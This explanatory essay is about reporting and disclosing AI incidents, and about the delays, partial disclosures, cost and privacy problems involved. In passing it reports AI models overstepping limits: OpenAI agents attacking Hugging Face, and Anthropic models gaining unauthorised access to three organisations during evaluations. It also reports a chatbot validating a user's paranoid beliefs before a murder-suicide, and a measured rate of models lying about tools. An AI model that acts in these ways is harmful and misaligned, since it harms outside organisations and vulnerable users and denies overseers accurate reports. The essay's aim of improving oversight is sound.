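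Sycophancy can be reportable in the EU, but only after serious harm. The same study includes a lawsuit alleging that a chatbot validated a user's paranoid beliefs before a murder-suicide. A developer that found its model had contributed to such a death would have to report the case in the EU, but not earlier conversations in which the model had validated delusions without such a result.

### Disclosure after the event

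In some of the most serious incidents of 2026, there was no ordinary user who could post a transcript. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes an attack by its agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source on 20 July. Detailed reports followed on 26 August. According to Digital Trends' *A new watchdog is tracking when AI goes rogue* (2026), OpenAI staff had noticed warning signs in the agents some weeks before the attack.

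The delay was longer at Anthropic. On 30 July, the company disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported that month. Counting incidents by disclosure date would place both companies' incidents in July, even though Anthropic's began much earlier.

Companies may also disclose only part of what they have found. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, cites an Axios report from September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. Axios described the problem as "orders of magnitude more complex than what is publicly known." Some of these episodes may not be incidents, and many may prove harmless, but people outside the review cannot judge this until the companies publish how they chose the episodes and what they found.

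Some delay in publishing an incident is reasonable, because a company needs time to establish what happened and early publication could expose a weakness before anyone has fixed it. These are stronger reasons for withholding technical details than for saying nothing. A company can publish the date, the models involved and the type of behaviour first, and explain the cause later.

### The case for wider reporting, and its costs

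The observatory wants AI companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents and, according to Digital Trends, is also pressing the UK government to require formal reporting. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. Each would reach cases that the others miss, because companies can examine logs, staff can report what their employer has overlooked, and users can describe harm that happened after the conversation ended.

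Near misses are particularly useful to record because they are more common than disasters and can reveal the same fault earlier. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine cases from safety-critical industries for lessons, and considers near misses alongside mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. Standard forms would also make reports easier to compare. The OECD has reduced 88 possible criteria for describing an incident to 29, of which seven are mandatory.

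Cost is a strong objection to reporting every case. At GPT-5.4's measured rate of 206.8 per 100,000 turns, a billion turns would contain about two million cases of Lying About Tools. Reporting each one would overwhelm any agency and add little to what a good sample could show. For common behaviours, developers could instead publish rates for each model version, along with the definition of the behaviour and the number of responses examined. Full investigations would be reserved for rare and severe cases. Even this would be expensive for small companies, which is a reason to limit the duty to widely used models.

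Privacy is harder to protect because the most informative evidence is often a private conversation. Shaffer Shane and colleagues used only public posts, removed usernames before showing any posts, and chose language models that do not retain inputs for training. Yet their published table links to the original posts, so readers can still identify many of the people involved. A company's report to a regulator could include much more sensitive material from users who never chose to share it. Anonymised summaries reduce that risk, but they can remove the details needed to tell whether two incidents had the same cause.

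Even with more reporting, some incidents would still go unreported. Many users never notice a fault, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that confidentiality prevents many professional developers from posting transcripts. Companies' reporting deadlines start when they discover an incident or learn that their model was involved, so a company that searches less will have fewer incidents to report. It may look safer than a more diligent competitor, although Atherton and McGregor caution against treating incident counts as safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure. If companies had to publish how many responses they had examined and how they had chosen them, readers could at least tell whether a low count was due to a superficial search.
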